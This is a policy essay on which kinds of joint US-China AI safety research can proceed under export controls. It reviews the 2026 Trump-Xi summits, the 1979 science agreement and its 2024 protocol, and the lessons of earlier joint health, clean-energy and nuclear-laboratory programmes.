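# Which joint AI safety research between the United States and China can survive export controls

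## Rival powers, export controls and AI safety research

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each limits what the other can obtain. In September 2026 their governments nevertheless agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, though neither measure commits them to joint research. Whether American and Chinese scientists can also work together on AI safety depends on what the law lets them exchange, how much each government fears giving away, and whether any worthwhile research remains after both sides have held things back.

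AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The harm may come from people misusing a system, from a malfunction, or from a system that learned in training to pursue something its developers did not intend. Most of the work concerns models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Researchers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user break into a computer network. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Others collect and study incidents, much as air accident investigators do, or look for ways in which one party can check another's claims about its AI without seeing all of its secrets. Some of this work needs the newest models and a great deal of computing power, but some can be done on an ordinary university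 computer with a model that anyone can download.

### What export controls restrict

Export controls are laws that require a seller or researcher to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries, organisations or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of them. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may send controlled items to without a licence. Whether an exchange needs a licence can therefore depend as much on who the partner is as on what is sent.

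The most visible AI export controls apply to chips. Developers train and run advanced models on thousands of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs many of the best. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, remained the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get, and only with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because China was trying to build its own chips.

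Export controls can also cover the models themselves. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Weights are stored in a file, so one leaked copy gives away the whole model, whereas a buyer of chips has to keep buying. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights secret and only let outsiders send in questions and read the answers.

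Know-how is the hardest of the three to control. It covers technical information in documents, source code and conversation, and it can be exported without crossing a border. If an American engineer shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in California, US law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. However, US rules largely exempt fundamental research, meaning research intended for publication without restriction. Most of the joint academic work that is possible falls under this exemption.

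Washington's reasons for its restrictions include preventing theft and staying ahead of China. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal the most advanced AI from American companies, as Axios reported in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers, AsiaOne reported. A government worried about theft will guard weights and trade secrets but has little cause to object to joint research that would be published anyway. If it wants above all to stay ahead, however, it may object to anything that makes Chinese models better, including good safety methods, which can make a model more reliable and so more useful.

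In 2025 Beijing put export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, in response to US tariffs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of expert comments on the year's first summit, described Beijing's fear that American firms will build powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stay exposed. The contributor thought this gave China a real incentive to agree on practices against misuse and on crisis communication. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more US chip curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

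### The summits of 2026

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. The first meeting, in Beijing on 14 May, lasted two hours and fifteen minutes and produced Chinese commitments on American soybeans, energy and aircraft, according to Asia Times (2026). AI received little attention. In *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the Washington think tank CSIS noted that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The meeting's lasting result was a shared phrase, as the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May. Xi was to visit Washington in the autumn.

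By July officials were planning a dialogue on AI for that visit, with the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property at the top of the agenda, Asia Times reported. The talks began a few days early, on Sunday 20 September, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that they had concentrated on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI part the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Outside those consultations, American and Chinese officials had already held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

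Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording (羊城派, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*,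 2026).

The September texts offer researchers little, because exchanging views commits nobody to a shared experiment, a shared data set or a laboratory visit. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The treasury secretary and vice premier who run the AI talks also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could stall the talks. Their seniority could also help, since they can settle things that a science agency cannot.

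Bessent went somewhat further on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest any American official came in public that autumn to inviting technical work. He also described the American aim towards China as "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the presidents were to meet again, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

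Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described a warm mood despite fresh friction over the chip restrictions. The main news on AI came a day later, and only from the American side, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He insisted that competition over AI would not affect this understanding, AsiaOne reported.

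The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and does not mention military decisions. If Bessent's version is right, the understanding goes beyond Xi and Biden's November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "major" is undefined, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now it is best read as a statement of intent by the two leaders, and Xi has not publicly repeated the military part.

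It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the AI Dialogue took place. The talks were still to come on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The think tank Brookings scheduled an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for 23 November on how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the incident channel. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or been postponed. Officials may have combined it with the Shenzhen meeting, which Bessent had said beforehand would advance the dialogue, but this is a guess.

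A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne listed two trade matters for it, final agreement on tariff cuts for some $30 billion of goods in each direction and the fate of a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027, but did not list AI. Xinhua reported that the two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. That plan may include AI.

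### Three tests for a joint project

Scientific cooperation under export controls is difficult between the United States and China, but success there would matter most, because safety work that excludes either country leaves out many of the most capable models. Cooperation between the United States and an ally such as Britain faces far fewer restrictions, so it reveals little about what can survive between rivals. The United States and China also have a long record to learn from, because a science agreement between their governments has been in force since 1979. Russia falls outside this case because the talks between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, also on 19 November, were about nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

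A proposal for joint research between the two has to pass three tests:

1. The work must be lawful without a licence that the government is unlikely to grant.
2. The work must not help the rival more than it helps safety.
3. The work must be useful despite what each side withholds.

A project passes the licence test if, under both American and Chinese law, it needs no licence or only one that officials routinely grant. A project that depends on shipping top Nvidia chips to a laboratory in Beijing fails, however good its purpose, because nobody can hire staff and set dates around a licence that officials will probably never grant.

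Weighing the help to a rival against the gain in safety takes more judgment, because the two have no common unit. Safety and capability also overlap, since a method that explains why a model fails at a task may show its developer how to fix the failure. A government can at least ask what the partner could do after the project that it could not do before, and whether the partner could have learned the same from published papers. The gain in safety is the harm that the work would prevent. Some of that harm would fall at home, because an accident with either country's model can hurt people in the other. Each government makes this judgment for itself, so both must find a project acceptable.

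Usefulness is the test diplomats can most easily forget. Two teams may find a project that is legal and reveals nothing sensitive, but still learn nothing from it, because neither side will show the other the models that worry people.

Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. Publishing everything makes it much easier for a project to comply with American export law, but it gives every rival the results. Excluding the best models protects secrets but may leave researchers studying systems too weak to matter. If an American and a Chinese university jointly checked whether an open-weight model deceives its users and published their findings, they would probably need no licence, and neither country would gain much advantage. But their findings may not hold for the stronger models that companies in both countries keep private.

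## What the US–China science agreement covers since 2024

In December 2024, the United States and China narrowed their Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology at Washington's request. The State Department announced that the agreement would not help to develop a category of technologies that includes AI. A US agency that wanted to study AI safety with a Chinese ministry would naturally start with this agreement, because it is the two governments' existing legal framework for joint research. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. American and Chinese agencies have since used it for work on subjects such as influenza, birth defects and agricultural pests.

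### How the agreement works

The science agreement sets the terms on which US and Chinese agencies may work together, and the agencies then write their own agreements under it. It provides no funding and doesn't require any research. In late 2024, agencies had about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). These cover subjects including farming, biomedical research, nuclear safety and measurement standards. The US Departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Health and Human Services have the most.

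Article 2 of the founding text, the *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), lists fields such as agriculture, energy, space and health, and adds any other area of science and technology on which the two sides agree. Under Article 5, the partners settle the subject, procedures, funding and ownership of inventions in "implementing accords". Article 8 allows them to publish their results through the usual scientific channels unless an accord provides otherwise. That default suits AI safety research, which could then qualify as fundamental research.

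Article 6 makes all joint work subject to the laws of each country, so the agreement exempts nobody from export controls. A project that would otherwise need a BIS licence still needs one under the agreement.

A Joint Commission, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and China's Ministry of Science and Technology, plans and monitors the work. It is supposed to meet every year, but the heads of the two bodies have typically led a full meeting only every second year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreement has an annex on intellectual property, which the governments rewrote in 2018, and one on data, which they added in 2024. An administration can renew the agreement or let it lapse without a vote in Congress, because it is not a treaty that needs the Senate's consent.

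### Renewals and lapses

The agreement runs for five years at a time. According to the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, American leaders sometimes worried about it in its early decades, but none suggested letting it lapse.

Renewal became harder once the United States wanted new rules on intellectual property. The agreement was due to expire in April 2016, and the two countries extended it by a year to negotiate a new American annex, according to the library record for the *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (1979) at NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The talks overran, and the agreement ended on 26 October 2017. Three months later, officials revived it with a six-month extension backdated to 27 October, according to the U.S. State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018).

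One of the problems was that the agreement conflicted with Chinese law. The agreement called for partners to share rights in what they invented together, but China's rules on technology imports gave any improvement to the party that made it. In practice, this meant that improvements made in China belonged to the Chinese side, according to Mark Cohen, who writes about Chinese intellectual property law on the blog China IPR. The science ministry could not fix this alone, because the import rules came from the State Council, China's cabinet, and outranked the agreement.

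The 2018 annex avoided the conflict by urging the partners to negotiate who owned a joint invention and by letting a researcher's rights depend on whether they were a visitor or an employee. The first Trump administration then renewed the agreement for five years, in June 2018 according to the Congressional Research Service and in September according to Cohen. China revised its import rules in March 2019, after the United States filed a case at the World Trade Organization.

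The agreement was next due to expire on 27 August 2023. Reuters reported that the State Department asked for a six-month extension to seek authority to negotiate stronger terms, and stressed that this did not commit it to a longer renewal. The protocol for that extension, *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023), is dated 31 August, four days after the deadline. A second six-month extension followed in February 2024. The two sides had still not agreed when it expired on 27 August, and they had no science agreement for the next three and a half months.

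On 13 December 2024, American and Chinese officials exchanged notes in Beijing to amend the agreement and extend it for five years. They backdated the extension to 27 August, so it runs until August 2029. Republicans in Congress had wanted to leave the decision to Trump, who was five weeks from taking office. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, called the renewal an attempt "to tie the hands of the incoming administration" (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). The Washington Times (2024) reported that a group of lawmakers asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to stop work on it until the inauguration. Trump has nonetheless left the agreement in place.

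### What the 2024 protocol changed

The State Department published the amended text in April 2025, and it drew little attention. Cohen wrote one of the few detailed commentaries on it, and Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy wrote another, *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by CSIS.

**Who can take part.** The 2024 protocol limits the agreement to work between governments. In Article 4 of the 1979 text, the two governments had also promised to encourage contacts between universities and other institutions. American officials had always thought the agreement covered only government work, while Beijing had read it as support for all scientific cooperation, according to CSIS. American universities therefore lose little formally. Their Chinese partners may lose more, because they can no longer cite an agreement between the two governments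 when a cautious official asks why they are working with Americans. Cohen thinks the change is a mistake because private participants are often more vulnerable than government ones when relations are bad.

The change is especially awkward for AI safety because much of the expertise is in universities and companies, and the companies hold the models that most need study.

The earlier agreement was open to nearly any field, including the social sciences, but the new one concentrates on the hard sciences and, according to the State Department, on basic research. Agencies must also clear technological projects within the US government beforehand, according to China IPR. Han and Razdan report in *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years* that a State Department spokesperson described this as a stronger review, by several agencies, of current and future projects.

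**Safety of visiting researchers.** Washington asked for protections for researchers because it feared for American scholars doing fieldwork in China. The protocol calls for the "safety, well-being and fair treatment" of scientists and says neither government should arbitrarily detain or threaten people over their joint work or impose exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country. The promise of prompt entry and exit for staff and equipment was already in Article 7 of the 1979 text, in the same words, though CSIS presents it as part of the change.

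The exit-ban clause uses "should", while the promise on entry and exit uses "shall". In agreements of this kind, "should" usually marks an expectation rather than an obligation, so the clause gives a detained researcher's government grounds to complain but probably little more. Even so, an American who knows how an advanced model works would want such an assurance before visiting a Chinese laboratory, and no informal arrangement offers it.

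A new annex on transparency and reciprocity gives agencies an optional way to exchange government data. Chinese data had become harder to access since China's 2021 data security law. For AI safety, the annex could in principle cover test results or incident records held by government bodies, but it would not cover the much larger stock held by companies.

All work under the agreement must comply with national law and now must also respect each side's international obligations. Cohen found a flaw in the Chinese version, which translates "regulations" with a word for a lower grade of rule. He fears that a minor Chinese rule could therefore override the agreement's ownership terms. According to the State Department, the protocol also strengthens dispute settlement. It does not require the two sides to tell each other about patents from joint work, which Cohen considers a missed opportunity.

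### Whether the text excludes AI

An official quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described the agreement as cooperation on basic research of mutual benefit, such as earthquake sensor data. On the day of the signing, the State Department said the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). These technologies include AI, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*.

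Other accounts presented this statement about the agreement as one of its provisions. McKenzie wrote that the agreement "explicitly excludes" work on developing such technologies, but she was relaying the State Department, and nobody outside the two governments could read the text then. A week later, Lan (2024) went further in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, writing that the protocol left out work on AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. Lan did not cite a clause either.

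Other Chinese sources described the agreement differently. Xinhua's official report, *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024), mentions no exclusion. Wang and Hao's article in the newspaper Global Times, *清楚彼此关切,合作取得重要突破!中美科技合作协定续签5年*, mentions the limits but attributes them to the American statement. China Daily (2024) paraphrases a Shanghai researcher who saw the agreement as a framework for tackling shared challenges such as AI.

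The two commentaries that draw on the published text are better evidence, and neither mentions a clause that names AI or "critical and emerging technologies". CSIS lists no technology ban among the main changes and concludes that the agreement leaves room for new projects where the two countries share an interest. Cohen writes that the narrower scope is meant to avoid work on sensitive technologies, but he does not quote the clause on scope, so he may mean a general restriction in the text or only the purpose behind the changes.

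The exclusion of AI is probably American policy, which Washington applies through the limit to basic research and its own internal review, rather than a term of the agreement. If so, Washington could lift the exclusion alone, without having to negotiate an amendment with Beijing. Beijing never publicly asked for the exclusion and would probably not object to lifting it.

### Whether AI safety could count as basic research

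Basic research is done to understand how something works, without a particular product in mind. Whether research is fundamental depends instead on whether the researchers intend to publish it. A university that builds a better tool for testing chatbots and publishes it is doing fundamental research, but most funders would call the work applied. A joint project between agencies would need to be basic to fit the science agreement and fundamental to avoid needing an export licence.

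One argument for including AI safety is that the State Department ruled out help with the *development* of emerging technologies, and a study of why a model deceives its users does not develop a new one. The existing sub-agreements also support including it. They cover nuclear safety, so the two governments have found a way to work on the dangers of a technology whose most sensitive parts they keep from each other. They also cover measurement, and much of the work on evaluations involves measuring a model's behaviour reliably.

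However, any agency reviewing the project would point out that research into how a model works can also help improve it. The fields that American officials had in mind are also very different from AI. One official named oceanography, seismology, meteorology, agriculture and health, according to AFP's *US-China renew stalled scientific cooperation agreement*. In most of these fields, researchers study something that neither country built. Understanding an earthquake gives nobody a commercial lead, whereas an AI model is a company's product, and understanding it better may be worth a great deal of money. The nuclear comparison has a weakness too, because reactor safety engineers have had decades to work out which information is safe to share.

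The agreement's wording favors including AI safety research, but officials would probably not approve most of it at present. Projects on the mathematics of how neural networks learn, or on the inner workings of a small open-weight model, would be much easier to defend than others because they are basic research by any ordinary definition. Testing a company's unreleased model is not basic research, and the agreement does not cover companies. Incident notices are not research, so they would need a basis other than this agreement.

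### What an agency would have to sign

An American agency would need an implementing accord with a Chinese counterpart. The most likely candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, because measurement is an established field of cooperation. BIS is also part of the Commerce Department, which might make it easier to get advice on export law but would also put the project close to the officials most likely to object.

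The accord would have to define its subject narrowly enough to pass the American review. "AI safety" would invite a refusal, but "statistical methods for comparing the results of repeated tests on published models" might not. The accord would also need terms on funding, ownership of any inventions and publication. The partners should probably commit to publishing everything, because the agreement otherwise allows them to withhold results, and arranging to do so would weaken their claim to be doing fundamental research.

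They should also give the accord its own expiry date. Article 11 of the 1979 agreement protects accords if the agreement ends, but some accords expire with it, and negotiators had to extend those separately in 2018. After the agreement's lapses in 2017 and 2024, a team planning several years of experiments would be unwise to depend on the next renewal.

All cooperation under the agreement also depends on available funds, and CSIS describes deep cuts to American research budgets. It also cites guidance that bars recipients of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, from sharing the money with foreign collaborators. That guidance would not apply to an AI project under another agency, but it shows how a legal project can still fail for lack of money.

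### Comparison with the AI Dialogue

Joint AI safety research has political backing under the AI Dialogue of September 2026 that it lacks under the science agreement. However, the Dialogue has almost none of the agreement's legal provisions.

| | Science agreement | AI Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed agreement, in force until August 2029 | Parallel public statements by the two governments |
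| Who leads | Science officials | US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier |
| Place of AI | Washington rules out help with developing it | The whole subject |
| What it provides for | Joint research, visits, exchange of data | Exchange of views, plus an incident channel |
| Ownership of results | Annex on intellectual property | Nothing announced |
| Protection for visitors | Clause against arbitrary exit bans | Nothing announced |

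Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the September results as a "consensus", which is less than a signed agreement. The dialogue is enough for officials to compare published testing methods, but it is a poor basis for a two-year experiment because it doesn't settle who owns the results or what happens if the police detain a visiting scientist.

If the leaders of the dialogue stated that certain safety questions count as basic research of mutual interest, an agency could sign an accord under the science agreement with political cover. Agencies could instead sign a separate memorandum on AI safety. That would avoid an argument over what the 2024 protocol allows, but they would have to negotiate new terms on ownership and visitors, which helped delay the science agreement for months.

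### Challenges to the agreement in 2025 and 2026

No American agency appears to have announced an AI project under the amended agreement. According to China IPR, press reports in April 2025, weeks after the new text came out, suggested that the State Department would close the office that handles science agreements.

In April 2026 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2026) complained to the State Department that agencies could sign sub-agreements without telling anyone, and that the government had no central record of them. The department replied on 14 May that it did have a way to track them, but that each agency decided which ones to report. On 17 June the committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to establish how many sub-agreements agencies had signed with China since 1979 and what they covered. It also asked the State Department's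 inspector general to assess whether reporting could become compulsory.

Congress had itself weakened this oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation law for 2003 required regular reports on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military, but Congress repealed the requirement in 2016. Compulsory reporting would probably slow a new accord on AI safety, and would give opponents an early chance to attack it. But it might protect the accord later, because a project that Congress has known about from the start is harder to portray as a secret giveaway.

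Universities have come under separate pressure. In July 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities", mainly unauthorised technology transfer. The list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, and the additions include Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). China's commerce ministry protested and promised to take "necessary measures". Some exchange on AI continues. Students from Yale and Renmin University discussed AI governance in Beijing in March, CGTN (2026) reported, and teachers from both countries met in Fujian province in April to compare how they teach AI and robotics. Neither event needed the science agreement, which since 2024 has given universities no support when a government objects to their partners.

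## What disputes over intellectual property and security did to earlier joint projects

Disputes over intellectual property made companies in the main US–China clean energy research programme hold back their inventions, but did not end the programme. Accusations of spying did more damage. In 1999 they ended exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories that had taken years to arrange, and nobody has fully restored them. Health researchers had fewer such problems, mostly because they had little to patent and no military secrets to protect.

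### Folic acid and influenza

Neural-tube defects, such as spina bifida, are severe malformations of the brain and spine that develop in the first weeks of pregnancy. Folic acid, a B vitamin, can prevent many of them if a woman takes it early enough. A public health campaign in China from 1993 to 1995 let researchers test whether a small daily dose, with no other vitamins, would be enough. Health workers asked women to take a 400-microgram pill every day from their premarital medical examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy. CDC, the US public health agency, evaluated the campaign with Beijing Medical University.

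*Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China* (1999) reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine. The study covered 247,831 women, of whom 130,142 had taken folic acid at some point before or during pregnancy. In a northern region where neural-tube defects were common, they affected 4.8 of every 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid and 1.0 among women who took it around the time of conception. In a southern region where the defects were rare, the rate was 1.0 without the pills and 0.6 with them. Northern women who took more than 80% of their pills cut their risk by 85%, with a margin of error from 62% to 94%. The southern reduction of 41% is much less certain, because the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 3% to 64%.

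*Prevención de defectos del tubo neural*, a Spanish-language review, classes the work as a prospective cohort study, in which researchers followed the women over time and compared those who took folic acid with those who didn't. The researchers did not assign women to take the pills or go without, so women who took them faithfully may also have eaten better or seen doctors more often. Those habits could explain part of the small effect in the south, but hardly a fivefold difference in the north.

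The Americans needed a large population with a high rate of birth defects, because an effect is much easier to detect when the condition is common. China had such a population and got a cheap remedy for a serious health problem. Neither side could own the result, since folic acid was an old vitamin and anyone could read the paper. CSIS credits this line of research with helping to prevent millions of birth defects.

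Cooperation on influenza surveillance was more difficult. Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples from many countries. CSIS calls the joint surveillance critical to improving the seasonal vaccine. But China has reportedly withheld strains that American vaccine makers needed, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. These disputes can therefore affect health research too. The flu work is more exposed than the folic acid study was because it needs new samples every season, and a government can stop deliveries whenever a sample becomes valuable or embarrassing.

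### The Clean Energy Research Center

Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the US–China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) in November 2009. Its teams began work in 2011 on energy-efficient buildings, cleaner coal and cleaner vehicles. The two countries split its five-year budget of $150 million equally, and half of the total came from companies and other partners, according to the *CERC Annual Report 2013–2014*. Each government paid only its own researchers.

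Unlike the folic acid study, CERC was supposed to produce things that companies could sell, so its founders planned for ownership disputes from the start. Everyone in a research area had to agree to a Technology Management Plan before any project could begin. GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), an audit for Congress, reports that these plans set out who would own what and committed the partners to negotiate in good faith over non-exclusive licences for joint inventions, which let an inventor license the same technology to several companies. CERC also ran five training workshops on intellectual property and had a panel of 26 volunteer experts, seven of them Chinese. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Statement of Considerations* (2010) records that the US government waived its own patent rights in what the American award winners invented.

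The plans did help at least once. An American participant wanted to license a technology to a Chinese company and remain free to license it to others in China, but the company wanted an exclusive licence. The American participant got the agreement it wanted and told GAO that the plan had helped settle the matter diplomatically. Eight of the 12 organisations that GAO asked about intellectual property found the plans helpful.

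But American participants rarely shared background intellectual property, meaning inventions from outside the programme. In the first five years, they let Chinese partners use it in only three of more than 80 projects. Two companies working on vehicles told GAO they would not share it in any joint research effort. Several companies said they would be wary of any potential competitor, and three had further doubts about China because they did not trust its courts to protect them.

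By the end of 2015 CERC had produced 26 patent applications and 15 products, by GAO's count. The applications are a poor measure of joint invention because they include work that one country's researchers did alone. Lewis (2014), in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration*, found that work involving both sides had produced "minimal" intellectual property. Participants told Lewis that the plans had eased their worries, though few had tested whether anyone could enforce them. Researchers drafted CERC's first joint US–China agreement on intellectual property only in February 2017, six years after the work began, according to CERC-BEE's *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017). The agreement covered an open-source tool for checking how much energy buildings waste. Nobody appears to have published a count of patents held jointly by Americans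 and Chinese, but the number from CERC's first phase was probably close to zero.

The programme was still useful. Testing a battery over its whole life can take years, and the vehicle teams saved months by agreeing to share test data. The coal researchers took data from a Chinese power plant that captured carbon dioxide, modelled the same system at an American plant, and found that it could cost much less than they had first estimated. In both cases the partners exchanged measurements and kept their designs to themselves. This is encouraging for AI safety because test results are often easier to share than the model that produced them.

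CERC's leaders wanted projects closer to the market for its second five years. One of its legal experts warned that companies would then have more at stake, because they have invested more in a technology by that point. The Congressional Research Service describes CERC as a ten-year effort, and the governments do not appear to have agreed on a third phase.

### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and came home with a request for help with permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authority. The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security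 Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts this episode and adds that by 1994 Los Alamos scientists thought China might have got such help from Russia instead. Locks on Chinese warheads would have made Americans safer too, but Washington could not provide them without helping a nuclear rival improve its weapons.

Siegfried Hecker's account is unusually detailed, but he directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and pushed for the exchanges, so his own reputation is at stake. The formal programme began in July 1994, when the State Department asked the three American weapons laboratories to start scientific contacts with their Chinese counterparts. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Hecker had wanted to begin with basic science to build trust, but officials limited the work to arms control and the safeguarding of nuclear material, and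 six American government bodies supervised it.

The partners were careful about what they exposed. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), an account by a project manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, reports that no American money went to China. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mines, which would make it easier to tell mining blasts from secret nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared giving away data that would let the Americans work out how powerful past tests had been.

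The main joint project was a demonstration, held near Beijing in the summer of 1998, of how to guard and account for nuclear material. China provided the building, the material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans brought sensors, an alarm computer and accounting software. This was probably the closest the programme came to a finished result.

Meanwhile, a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October 1998 it widened the inquiry to include spying at the nuclear laboratories. A Chinese informant had shown the CIA in 1995 that China held detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. The Cox Report of 1999 concluded that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced nuclear weapons. China denied stealing anything and argued that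 much of the information was publicly available, according to the Arms Control Association.

In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Marco Di Capua (1999), who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that the report also attacked the exchanges themselves, arguing that visits and conferences gave China chances to meet American weapons scientists informally and target them for secrets. He replied that everyone involved had known about this risk from the beginning and had taken steps to control it, which the report did not discuss.

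A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage in April 1999. According to Hecker's summary, the panel found that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably used it to speed up its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also advised against abandoning scientific contacts, which could help with safety and nonproliferation. There is no good public evidence that China obtained the information through these exchanges. Congress and the agencies discouraged contact anyway, and China broke off all dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

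Attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research demanded a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Hecker writes that the American official responsible for the weapons laboratories could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The Chinese would not give way because the Cox Report had humiliated their scientists at home, where many people now believed the scientists had stolen their achievements.

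Work on the same subject resumed with a different partner. In 2005 Los Alamos led a demonstration of nuclear safeguards at a civilian Chinese institute. Before the 2008 Olympics, the laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. This civilian work later led to a national training centre for nuclear security, which opened in Beijing in 2016. China's weapons academy would not return to official exchanges without the letter, but it did send scientists to university workshops on nuclear terrorism, where they again met Hecker, who was by then at Stanford University.

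### How security measures reached unrestricted science

The Cox Report concerned laboratories that held secrets. Later American measures targeted money and contacts with China rather than the content of the research, so they also affected scientists who held no secrets.

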